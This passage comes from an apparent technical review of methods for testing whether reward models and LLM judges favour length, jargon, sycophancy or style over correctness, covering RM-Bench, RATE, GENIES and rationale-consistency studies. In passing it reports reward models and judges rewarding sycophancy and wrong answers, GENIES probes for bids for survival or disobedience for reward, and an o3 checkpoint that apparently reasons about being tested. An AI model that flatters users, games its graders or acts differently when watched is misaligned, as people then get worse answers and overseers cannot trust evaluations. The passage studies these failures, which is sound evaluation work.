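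For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users. For sycophancy, a language model wrote questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language technology. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites to cancel some of the side effects of rewriting.

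Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required expertise. They then calculated two rates for each model:

skew = pairs on which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs on which the model's choice differs from the human majority's / all pairs

If people prefer the list in 90% of pairs, a good model should prefer it about as often, so a skew of 50% is not necessarily ideal.

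Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork data and three language models acting as judges. Overall, the models preferred the answer with more of the feature being tested over 60% of the time, and their choices conflicted with the human majority's in about 40% of cases. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but the language-model judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

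Miscalibration is hard to interpret without the two skews. For jargon, it was above 50%. A model that picked the jargon version in a random 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people about 49% of the time, so there was no evidence that the reward models could distinguish appropriate jargon from inappropriate jargon. For structure, miscalibration was only 12.6%, but the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. A rule that always chose it would disagree with people on only about 10% of pairs, so the low figure doesn't show that the models can distinguish useful lists from unhelpful ones.

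The human labels were also less reliable for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people guessing at random would score 75% on average. The judges scored 85.7% on vagueness and 77.3% on jargon, but only 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. For length, the difference between 60.1% and 33.7% is still too large to be due to chance, but the majority's choice on any one pair means little, and so does a model's disagreement with it.

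The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature with the preferences of people and of the reward models on the edited pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, a slight preference against the features, and +0.36 for the models, a clear preference for them.

Some of this may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in the data. For jargon, though, the models' 47.5% is lower than the 54.4% in the training labels. The researchers acknowledge that the gap between the models and the human judges may partly be due to the test itself, since people may notice jargon more when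 little else differs.

To fix this, they fine-tuned the reward models on new counterfactual examples, an approach that raises its own data design problems. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer and kept the label. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

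Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. Only these two changes in miscalibration have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, and the new examples made them prefer lists less often.

### Crossing style with correctness

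When two answers differ only in style, which one is better depends on taste. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by varying correctness as well as style. In one example, a correct answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but it lowered one reward model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

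The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so the model can't simply reward the style of a stronger writer. For the chat questions, the researchers induced it to insert factual errors and had people check the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o then turned each detailed, formatted answer into a detailed plain-text version and a concise one. Three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one make nine pairs per prompt:

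| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy cell, the same style as the wrong answer in the normal cell, and the less elaborate style in the hard cell. A model that rewarded only correctness would score 100% in all three, while one that rewarded only the more elaborate style would score 100%, 50% and 0%, which averages 50%.

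*Open Rubric System* (2026) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) give scores for a recent family of reward models. *Patterning in Practice* adds scores for a model trained on the older Skywork data, before and after an attempt to remove the model's style bias by weighting some training pairs more heavily.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
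| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| The same, with reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The first four models score within 10 points of each other on the easy pairs but differ by up to 44 points on the hard ones. The best model has largely overcome the problem, but its score still drops 8.5 points when the wrong answer has better style than the right one, compared with when their styles match. An average can hide such a drop. *Skill-RM* reports an average of 91.5% for its 27-billion-parameter system, which could include a hard score as low as 74.5%.

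Reweighting the data raised the hard score by 14.2 points and lowered the easy score by 14.0. The normal score fell slightly, so the model relied less on style without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The weights were chosen using RM-Bench, with the goal of improving performance on hard pairs and worsening it on easy ones, so RM-Bench was no longer an independent test of the result. On RewardBench 2, the reweighted model scored 1.4 points lower than the original.

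### What else an edit changes

An edit rarely changes only the feature it targets, which is the main weakness of every test of this kind. To illustrate a longer answer, Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a sentence about exercise, but the new version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol levels, so it is more technical and informative as well as longer. RM-Bench has the same problem. In its chat domain, the concise wrong answers average 40 tokens and the detailed, formatted ones average 489. A summary that short could omit the error that made the answer wrong, so testers who copy the design should check that the error is still there.

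Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how badly a side effect can distort a measurement. They took film reviews and added typing errors only to those beginning with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that a vowel opening became a consonant opening, or the reverse, and to change nothing else. A sensible reward model shouldn't care about the first letter, but GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. One review received these scores:

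| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

A vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite. GPT-4o had corrected the errors in both rewrites, so comparing them correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

The full procedure has four steps. The tester first marks whether each answer has the feature. A language model then rewrites the answer to reverse the feature, and rewrites the result to reverse it back. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the tester discards the original's score. Finally, the tester subtracts the score of the rewrite without the feature from the score of the rewrite with it, and averages the differences. If R is the reward, y the original, y′ the first rewrite and y″ the second,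 then

effect = R(y″) − R(y′) if the original has the feature, and R(y′) − R(y″) if it doesn't.

Reber and colleagues advise considering answers that have the feature separately from answers that don't, because removing the feature may have a larger or smaller effect than adding it.

The double-rewrite method provably gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of everything else. In the film-review test, where the true effect was almost certainly zero, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typing errors, while the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew.

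On real reward models, rewriting twice gave much smaller effects for length than plainly comparing long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the same double rewrite on newer models and found that these models chose the longer version far more often than people did. The correction is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

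The first assumption can easily fail. If a rewriter drops the safety warning whenever it shortens an answer, and doesn't restore one when it lengthens an answer, a second rewrite won't cancel the change. Something similar may have happened with vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which told GPT-4o to touch on a wide range of aspects for a vague answer and to develop the most relevant aspect for a specific one. In the paper's example, the vague answer is a series of headed points and the specific one is continuous prose. The same reward models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

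### Checking the edited pairs

Automatic checks can remove the worst edits. *DynaCF* rejects an edited answer if it is empty, is identical to the original, shares too few tokens with it, or, where numbers matter, doesn't preserve them. It requires more shared tokens for code and mathematics, because small edits there can make an answer wrong. But the two short answers about Schrödinger's cat would pass this kind of check because they differ by only one word, even though one is right and the other wrong.

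Reviewers can catch such cases. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests language models with scenarios in which an added fact changes which action is right. For each item, reviewers judged, yes or no, whether the added fact fitted the scenario and whether a reasonable reader could accept that the right action had changed. They approved 83 of 88 items. The researchers marked the five doubtful items but kept them, and found that dropping them changed each model's result by less than 0.3 percentage points. This comparison is worth copying because it shows whether bad items affect the conclusion.

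When testing a reward model, reviewers should first confirm that the edit changed the target feature. Safety and helpfulness graders can then score both versions without knowing which is the original. If an edit meant to change only the layout lowers the safety grade, the pair belongs in a different test. Reviewers should also write down any other differences they notice, because a yes-or-no form would not record, for example, that a vague answer also has headings.

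The share of faulty edits also limits what the tester can conclude. If reviewers find that 6% of the layout edits changed the substance, those edits could account for all of a 5% flip rate, though not all of a 40% one, and the model may have been right to change its verdict on them. Reviewers can estimate this share from a random sample, but a small sample can miss a problem. If 50 checked edits contain no faults, the true rate could still be about 6%.

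### What image tests got wrong

Image recognition researchers have used tests with conflicting features, or cues, for longer. The best-known one shows a network pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with an elephant's texture. The network's shape bias is s / (s + t), where s is the number of pictures it classifies by shape and t the number it classifies by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found faults in both the test's pictures and its score.

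The pictures did not properly separate shape from texture. The style-transfer program that made them left traces of shape in what was supposed to be texture. It also gave no control over the strength of each cue, so in some pictures one cue overwhelmed the other. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues, agreement on texture was poor, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A network that appears to prefer shape in such a picture may be unable to detect the texture.

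Both problems carry over to text. An edit can leave traces of the old feature or introduce another, so double rewriting and human checks are needed. Unequal strength is easier to overlook. In RM-Bench's chat domain, some hard pairs match a concise correct answer of about 40 tokens with a detailed wrong one of about 400. A model may choose the wrong answer because it can't detect the error or because it gives length more weight. The normal score helps distinguish these causes because it compares answers in the same style. A tester can also vary the size of the error and the difference in length, as with the safety and helpfulness gaps in conflict pairs.

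The shape bias score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that identifies 80% and 20%, although the second uses both cues far more. A reward model's sensitivity to each feature needs its own figure for the same reason. If removing a warning lowers the reward by 0.04 and adding a list raises it by 0.01, the warning has four times the effect of the list, but removing it still barely changes the reward.

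Kim and colleagues also object that the old test considered only a few preselected labels. If a network's first choice for a picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes "cat" look like its first choice. This problem matters less for a scalar reward model, which scores each answer separately. A generative judge that must choose between two answers has a similar problem, because it can't rate them as equally good. The judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had the option of a tie.

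The replacement test uses 6,000 images that each show only a shape or only a texture, and it ranks the correct label among all the network's labels. A standard network's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, so the choice of test reversed the conclusion. The new figure isn't necessarily the true one, because Kim and colleagues validated their test partly by checking that different training methods had the effects they expected. Showing the cues separately also measures how well a network recognizes each one, which may not predict which cue determines its answer when both are present. For a reward model with a priority rule, counterfactual pairs can show that a missing warning affects the score and a numbered list doesn't, but the developer still needs conflict pairs to find out whether the warning outweighs a large gain in helpfulness.

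## Testing on data where the training correlation is broken

A developer who controls the training can test the training process as well as the finished reward model. The developer trains a model on data where the intended rule and a rival rule always agree, then tests it on pairs where they disagree. The result shows which rule the model learns when the training data fit both.

### Setting up the experiment

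In the invented household data, 200 of the 1,000 pairs contain exactly one refusal. The refusal is the safer answer in 180 of these pairs, and equally safe but less helpful in the other 20. The developer removes those 20 and trains on the remaining 980 pairs. Every pair with exactly one refusal is now a pair in which the refusal is better under the intended rule. The model still learns from the other 800 pairs to prefer the more helpful of two equally safe answers.

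The test set is the 20 removed pairs and perhaps 80 new ones like Full against Refusal. A model that applies the intended rule gets them all right, while one that prefers refusals gets them all wrong.

The training labels should come from the written rule and the graders' marks. The hired workers chose the refusal in only 155 of the 180 pairs where it was safer, so under their labels the refusal would lose in 25 pairs and the correlation would no longer be perfect.

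When a program can detect the feature, the developer can often build both the training set and the test set by filtering existing data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did this with restaurant reviews in a sentiment task. The 4,038 training examples were positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that don't. The 4,279 test cases were positive reviews that don't mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do.

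A low test score has several possible causes, so the developer needs two more measurements. Accuracy on held-out pairs like those in the training data shows whether the model learned anything. The accuracy of a second model, trained on pairs that separate the rules, shows whether the base model can learn to judge such pairs. Repeating the main run with different random seeds also helps, because when the data favour neither rule, chance may decide which one the model learns.

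### Why a change of subject is not enough

An ordinary out-of-distribution test also uses test data that differ from the training data. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which concerns reward models for images and text, describes the usual method, in which researchers collect datasets from several environments, train on one and test on the others. A shortcut that works in the training environment may also work in the others. For example, if refusals are usually safer for both household and cooking questions, a model that learned from household questions to prefer refusals will score well on both.

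Sometimes a change of subject does break the correlation. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses a task in which a model must pick the odd one out of five foods. If every training example contains four fruits and one other food, the model can always answer correctly by picking the food that isn't a fruit, but that rule won't help it find the one sauce among four vegetables. Ordinary reward models trained on one category often did no better on the others than the 20% expected from guessing, probably because they had learned the shortcut. The test revealed the shortcut only because the researchers knew which rule would stop working.

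### The GENIES experiments

The largest study of this kind on reward models, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), examined whether a model trained on answers that people can check would also judge answers that they can't. Nobody can measure this directly, so the researchers built 69 distribution shifts as stand-ins. Each shift pairs a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. In every shift, the intended rule is to prefer the answer that follows the instruction.

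The shifts fall into eight categories. Six involve large changes that don't target any particular shortcut:

- skill, such as from Python programming to US history
- answer quality, such as from code with many bugs to code with few or none
- difficulty, from easy problems to hard ones
- similarity to the pretraining text, such as from normal Python to a version with altered syntax
- encoding, such as from English to Spanish
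- context, such as from answering mathematics questions to writing exam questions

The other two categories test for specific failures. The "spurious cues" shifts break a known correlation. In one of these shifts, the preferred answer is always shorter in the source set and always longer in the target set. The "unwanted personas" shifts test whether models prefer answers that sound like a certain kind of person, such as one who shares common misconceptions or who disobeys an instruction when offered $100.

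ChatGPT wrote all or part of most of the 68 datasets. When an undergraduate checked samples from seven of them, the student's choices matched the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% on a set where the task is to pick which Reddit comment got more upvotes. Three of 21 sampled programming examples had problems, including comments that revealed where the bugs were.

Clymer and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The models did well on many of the large changes. A model trained on Python problems reached 84% accuracy on US history. A developer who saw only this result might conclude that the model had learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

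The probing shifts contradict that conclusion. Models trained on the same programming data scored 58.8% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 42.4% on questions that explicitly asked for a wrong answer. A model trained on pattern puzzles scored 13.2% on reasoning questions that tempt people into a typical mistake. Guessing would give 50%, so this model consistently preferred the mistake. The same base model scored 100% after training on such questions, so it was capable of answering them correctly. Some probing shifts caused no trouble. For example, a model trained on the pattern puzzles scored 94.4% on one of the sycophancy sets.

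Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models favoured personas resembling internet text over instruction-following. They base this on a comparison with a "zero-shot" rule that picks the answer with the lower perplexity, meaning the one to which the language model assigned a higher average probability per token before reward training. The reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of target examples but picked the correct answer on only 66%.

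The reason is less clear. Predictability could be an ordinary shortcut, since the more predictable answer was also the right one in 78% of source examples for the large changes and 67% for the probing shifts. If so, the models' errors should overlap most with the zero-shot rule's errors when that rule fits the source data well, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training picks up features common in the pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they call their evidence for this weak. The tests establish that the models were not judging instruction-following reliably, but any account of what they had learned instead is still a hypothesis.

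Larger models did better on the six categories of large changes but not, on average, on the probing shifts. Across all 69 shifts, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.90 with that of the 30-billion-parameter model, so a developer can try such an experiment on a small model first. All the models were within a factor of about ten in size, however, and the correlation may not hold over larger gaps.

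### The 15-shift benchmark and the methods compared

Clymer and colleagues kept 15 shifts as a benchmark for training methods. They chose the shifts for variety and because standard fine-tuning generalized poorly on them, so the scores don't estimate how often reward models fail in general. Six are probing shifts: answer length, requested wrong answers, misconceptions, sycophancy, bids for survival or influence, and offers of a reward for disobedience. The other nine are large changes of subject, difficulty, quality, language or context.

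The main score is called differential elicitation:

DE = (S − Z) / T,

where S is the accuracy on the target set after training on the source set, Z is the zero-shot rule's accuracy on the target set, and T is the best accuracy reached by training on target data. For the move from programming to TruthfulQA, S is 58.8%, Z is 40.7% and T is 93.9%, so DE is 19%. A method that always did as well as training on the target data would average about 48% on the benchmark.

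Three of the seven methods are LoRA, prompt tuning (which trains only an artificial prompt) and few-shot classification (which puts five source examples in the prompt). The other four look for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good answers from bad ones. Mass mean shift (MMS) subtracts the average activations for bad answers from those for good ones. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) does something similar with other parts of the network, and the researchers tried it with two prompts. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and contrastive representation arithmetic (CRA) add "yes" or "no" after a question about whether the answer obeys the instruction, and compare the resulting activations.

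| Method | Average DE on the 15 shifts | Accuracy when trained and tested on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| MMS | 12% | 86% |
| LAT, first prompt | 9% | 84% |
| CRA | 9% | 85% |
| LAT, second prompt | 4% | 80% |
| CCS | 4% | 53% |
| LoRA | 4% | 94% |
| Few-shot | 1% | 61% |
| Zero-shot rule | 0% | 55% |
| Prompt tuning | −1% | 84% |
| Random guessing | −1% | 50% |

LoRA had the highest accuracy on familiar data, but its DE was only 5 points above random guessing. A developer who chose a training method by agreement accuracy would have picked LoRA over MMS.

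MMS's lead is less impressive than it looks. In the per-shift scores, nearly two thirds of its advantage over LoRA comes from the length shift, where MMS gets a DE of 63%, LoRA gets 0%, and random guessing would get 52%. These figures imply that LoRA chose the wrong answer almost every time, as a model that always preferred the shorter answer would, while MMS was right about 60% of the time. MMS also scored close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

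The length shortcut was also unusually hard to remove. Clymer and colleagues replaced some of the 650 source examples with target examples and trained the LoRA model again. For most shifts, six target examples completely changed the results. On the length shift, the model still preferred shorter answers even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that rule. Its training loss fell to nearly zero, so it may have memorized the 65 or so exceptions. A developer can estimate how many conflict pairs it takes to remove a shortcut by raising the conflict rate step by step.

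LLaMA-30B is several generations old, and there don't seem to be any published GENIES results for newer models, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a current reward model would fail. Forecasting seems to be a poor substitute for a new run. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how fine-tuning one behaviour into a language model would affect others, and the best forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the measured effects. Those experiments used policies, and reward models may be easier or harder to predict.

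### Varying the strength of the correlation

A developer can also vary how much of the training data contains the spurious feature. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI did this with the feature in either 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained policies, not reward models, using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the preferred answers; DPO; and KTO, which learns from answers marked as good or bad.

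The nine training datasets covered three tasks: mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. Some datasets added a feature, such as a date, only to the correct answers. Others restricted the answers, for example to numbers from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three model sizes.

| Task and pattern in the preferred answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
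|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: answer from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Maths: certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Document: certain words | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Document: a date | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
| Document: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |
| Document: answer found late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
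| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9% | 40.1 → 37.1% | 38.4 → 39.9% |
| Instructions: length limit and a fixed last word | 0 → 0% | 3.9 → 4.2% | 0.1 → 0.2% |
| Instructions: banned word and a fixed last word | 0 → 0% | 11.9 → 13.3% | 0.2 → 0.6% |

SFT lost 36 points when the preferred answer was always "no answer", but gained 10 when the mathematics answers were restricted to small numbers. Most other changes were small. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The 70-billion-parameter model fell furthest in the "no answer" condition under SFT, from 47.2% to 7.0%, but held up best under KTO. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task.

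Several of the flat results are probably weak evidence about shortcuts. A policy that has learned to put a date in every answer can still answer correctly, and the test measures only correctness. On two of the instruction tasks, most scores were already near zero and had no room to fall. The largest fall came from a policy that always replies "no answer", because that shortcut is incompatible with answering correctly. A test of this design needs such an incompatibility to detect a shortcut.

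The study also has no training set without the planted feature. SFT was about 25 points behind DPO in mathematics when only 10% of the data contained the feature, and without a run at 0% it is unclear whether the feature contributed to that gap. The DPO results also may not carry over to scalar reward models. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that, if the underlying network stays fixed, a training step changes a scalar model's score for an answer only through the network's internal representation of that answer. This helps to explain why implicit reward models, the kind DPO trains, rely more on specific tokens, and scalar models could therefore respond differently to a planted word.

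### Checking the test on models with a known rule

A test meant to tell two rules apart should be able to do so on reward models whose rule the developer already knows. To make such a model, the developer labels the training pairs by a rival rule, such as helpfulness alone, and trains a reward model on them. The developer then uses held-out pairs labelled the same way to confirm that the model learned the rival rule. On conflict pairs labelled by the intended rule, this model should score close to 0%. If it scores 60%, some of the pairs probably don't contain the intended conflict.

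The test also needs models trained on the intended rule, to check for false alarms. *How to train your model organism* (2026) includes normal behaviour when it calibrates automated auditors on three medical models, each with one planted bias. The auditor starts with ten observations: three that show the bias, two with the patient's demographic details swapped, and five ordinary ones. If it saw only the three that show the bias, an auditor that reports a bias in every model would seem accurate.

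In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that it is easier to detect an extreme model than to rank subtle ones. They studied policies, not reward models. In one test, they told the policy in its prompt that the automated grader preferred one harmless coding style, such as double quotes, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how far the policy's style followed the grader's preference.

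To validate this test, they instructed the model to satisfy the grader, the users or the leadership above all else, and the test identified the chosen target every time. They then removed the instruction and compared an early and a late checkpoint (saved version) from the training of OpenAI's o3. They expected the late checkpoint to follow the grader more, and a separate method based on fine-tuning found that it did. But in the prompt-based test, the early checkpoint shifted more when the preferences were in the system or developer message. With the preferences in the user's message, the two checkpoints shifted almost equally when the grader opposed the leadership (50 points for the early one and 48 for the late one), and the late one shifted more when the grader opposed the users (69 points against 56).

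Højmark and colleagues think that the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested, which obscured its preferences. It was also worse at following instructions in general. Nobody knows the true order independently, so the prompt-based test may not be the one at fault. Still, success with planted targets did not guarantee a useful ranking. An explicit order in the prompt influences a model much more strongly than a tendency acquired in training does, and Højmark and colleagues warn that even targets planted by light fine-tuning may be superficial.

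A scalar reward model doesn't write out reasoning about whether it is being tested, but subtle differences are still a problem. The developer can check whether a test detects them by training models on rules of graded strength. Suppose three models learn from labels based on weighted sums that count safety two, four and eight times as much as helpfulness. When the safety gap is 1, they should start choosing the less safe answer at helpfulness gaps just above 2, 4 and 8, respectively. If a test detects all three but can't rank them, the developer can use it to reject a model but not to choose between two candidates.

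### Choosing between this design and conflict pairs

Hand-built conflict pairs are the only option for testing somebody else's model, because they require only its scores. They are also a more direct test of a model about to go into use than training a second model on filtered data. The second model's result can't show whether the first learned the intended rule, because the two learned from different data. Even if the second model fails, the first may have seen enough conflict pairs to learn the rule.

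The experiment is more useful before the main training run, when the developer is choosing a base model or training method, or deciding how many conflict pairs to buy. If several base models are trained on the same 980 household pairs and only one then scores Full above Refusal, the developer has a good reason to start from that model. Testing finished models on conflict pairs couldn't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of differences in the training data.

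If GENIES is a guide, computing costs are modest, since its runs used about 650 examples and 100 training steps. Grading usually costs more. Unless a program can detect the rival feature, people have to grade the training pairs as well as the test pairs so the developer can remove the conflicts.

Both designs can rule out only the rival rules that their test pairs contradict. The broader target sets in GENIES have an advantage here. The offer of $100 revealed a failure that no audit of the source data would have listed, because the training pairs contained nothing like it. A developer testing a finished model can likewise add a few sets of unusual prompts to the conflict pairs, but will not always know which rule explains a failure.

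## Examining the model's reasons and internal representations

The tests so far use only a reward model's scores and verdicts. A developer can sometimes learn more from how the model reaches a verdict. A generative judge writes its reasons before it chooses an answer. A scalar model outputs only a number, but anyone with its weights can read and alter the internal representation behind that number.

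### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the reasons people give for a preference also appear in a judge's explanation. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which expert annotators explain their preferences in writing. The pairs covered general conversation, programming, science and several languages. GPT-5 split the explanations for each pair into separate points, merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks such as "B is better overall". The researchers kept pairs with three to seven points, averaging 4.4.

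The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that the judge identified the same fault on the same evidence, and 0 means that it missed the fault or mentioned it only in general terms. If s_ij is the score for matching human reason i with the judge's reason j, the total for a pair of answers is

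S = max over π of Σ s_ij, summed over the matches (i, j) in π,

where π is a set of matches that uses no reason twice. This one-to-one rule stops a broad remark such as "A ignores the instructions" from counting as a match for every specific fault. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

RC = (1/N) Σ S_k / n_k,

where N is the number of pairs and n_k is the number of human reasons for pair k.

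In one example, a user wants adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B and made four points: answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, chose B. o3 gave three of the points, for a score of 75%, and o3-mini gave none. o3-mini favoured B for its emoji and for labelling the adverts as under 100 characters in a heading, but didn't check their length.

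Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models for rationale consistency. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 overall, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also fell well behind Gemini 3 Pro on this measure, and the best models scored only about 0.4.

In these experiments, a judge gave the right label for the wrong reason. The paper calls this fault "deceptive alignment", but that term normally means that a model behaves well during training to protect different goals of its own, which the experiments don't test for.

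The measure seems stable. Replacing the language model that matches the reasons barely changed the scores (R² = 0.983), and the ranking of the judges was similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). But a low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, since they may include a real fault that no annotator mentioned. GPT-5 was also instructed to keep only criticisms, so a judge may get no credit for correctly praising the better answer. Developers who use the measure should also score one annotator's reasons against another's, because 0.4 may be closer to human performance than it looks.

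### Why flawed critiques often end in the right verdict

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes the problem to the small number of possible verdicts. Suppose a judge understands 60% of pairs and guesses between two verdicts on the rest. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If a model instead solved 60% of mathematics problems and guessed among 1,000 possible answers on the rest, fewer than one in 1,000 of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

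The researchers checked whether correct answers came with valid reasoning by comparing judges' critiques with human ones on preference pairs from HelpSteer3, and models' solutions with reference solutions on a set of mathematics problems. Invalid reasoning very rarely led to a correct mathematical answer. On the preference pairs, however, the critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

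Language models need human explanations to identify flawed critiques reliably. The researchers marked 49 critiques by hand and then had language models mark them too. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the hand marking 73% of the time when it assessed a critique directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique with the main points of a human one. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but a developer who asks a language model whether a judge's reasoning is sound, without giving it a human explanation for comparison, should expect many mistakes.

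### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the same judge by reinforcement learning. One earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other earned

R = R_rationale × R_outcome,

so a correct verdict was worth nothing unless at least one reason matched a human reason. R_rationale is the average precision of the list, which is higher when the matching reasons come first:

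R_rationale = (1/n) Σ P@k, summed over the positions k that hold a matching reason,

where n is the number of human reasons and P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. With four human reasons and matches in positions 1, 2 and 4, the reward is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. With matches in positions 3, 4 and 5, it is 0.36.

Both versions earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts during training, but their reasons diverged. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 with the verdict-only reward and rose to 0.37 with the combined one. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other grew from 18% of the verdict-only judge's list before training to 62% afterwards, compared with 0.05% for the judge with the combined reward.

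Better reasons also improved the verdicts. For the larger of two base models, the combined reward raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which tests harder knowledge and reasoning. A policy trained with the resulting judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, while one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. The gain in rationale consistency mostly did not carry over to the creative-writing pairs, which differ from the training data. Consistency on these pairs was 0.24 before training and 0.25 after it, although the verdict-only judge's consistency fell to 0.17.

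*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a less strict reward, in which a correct verdict earns 1 and a good critique adds a bonus, so a lucky guess is still rewarded. Its 7-billion-parameter judge averages 63.4% across seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it.

### Whether the written reasons decide the verdict

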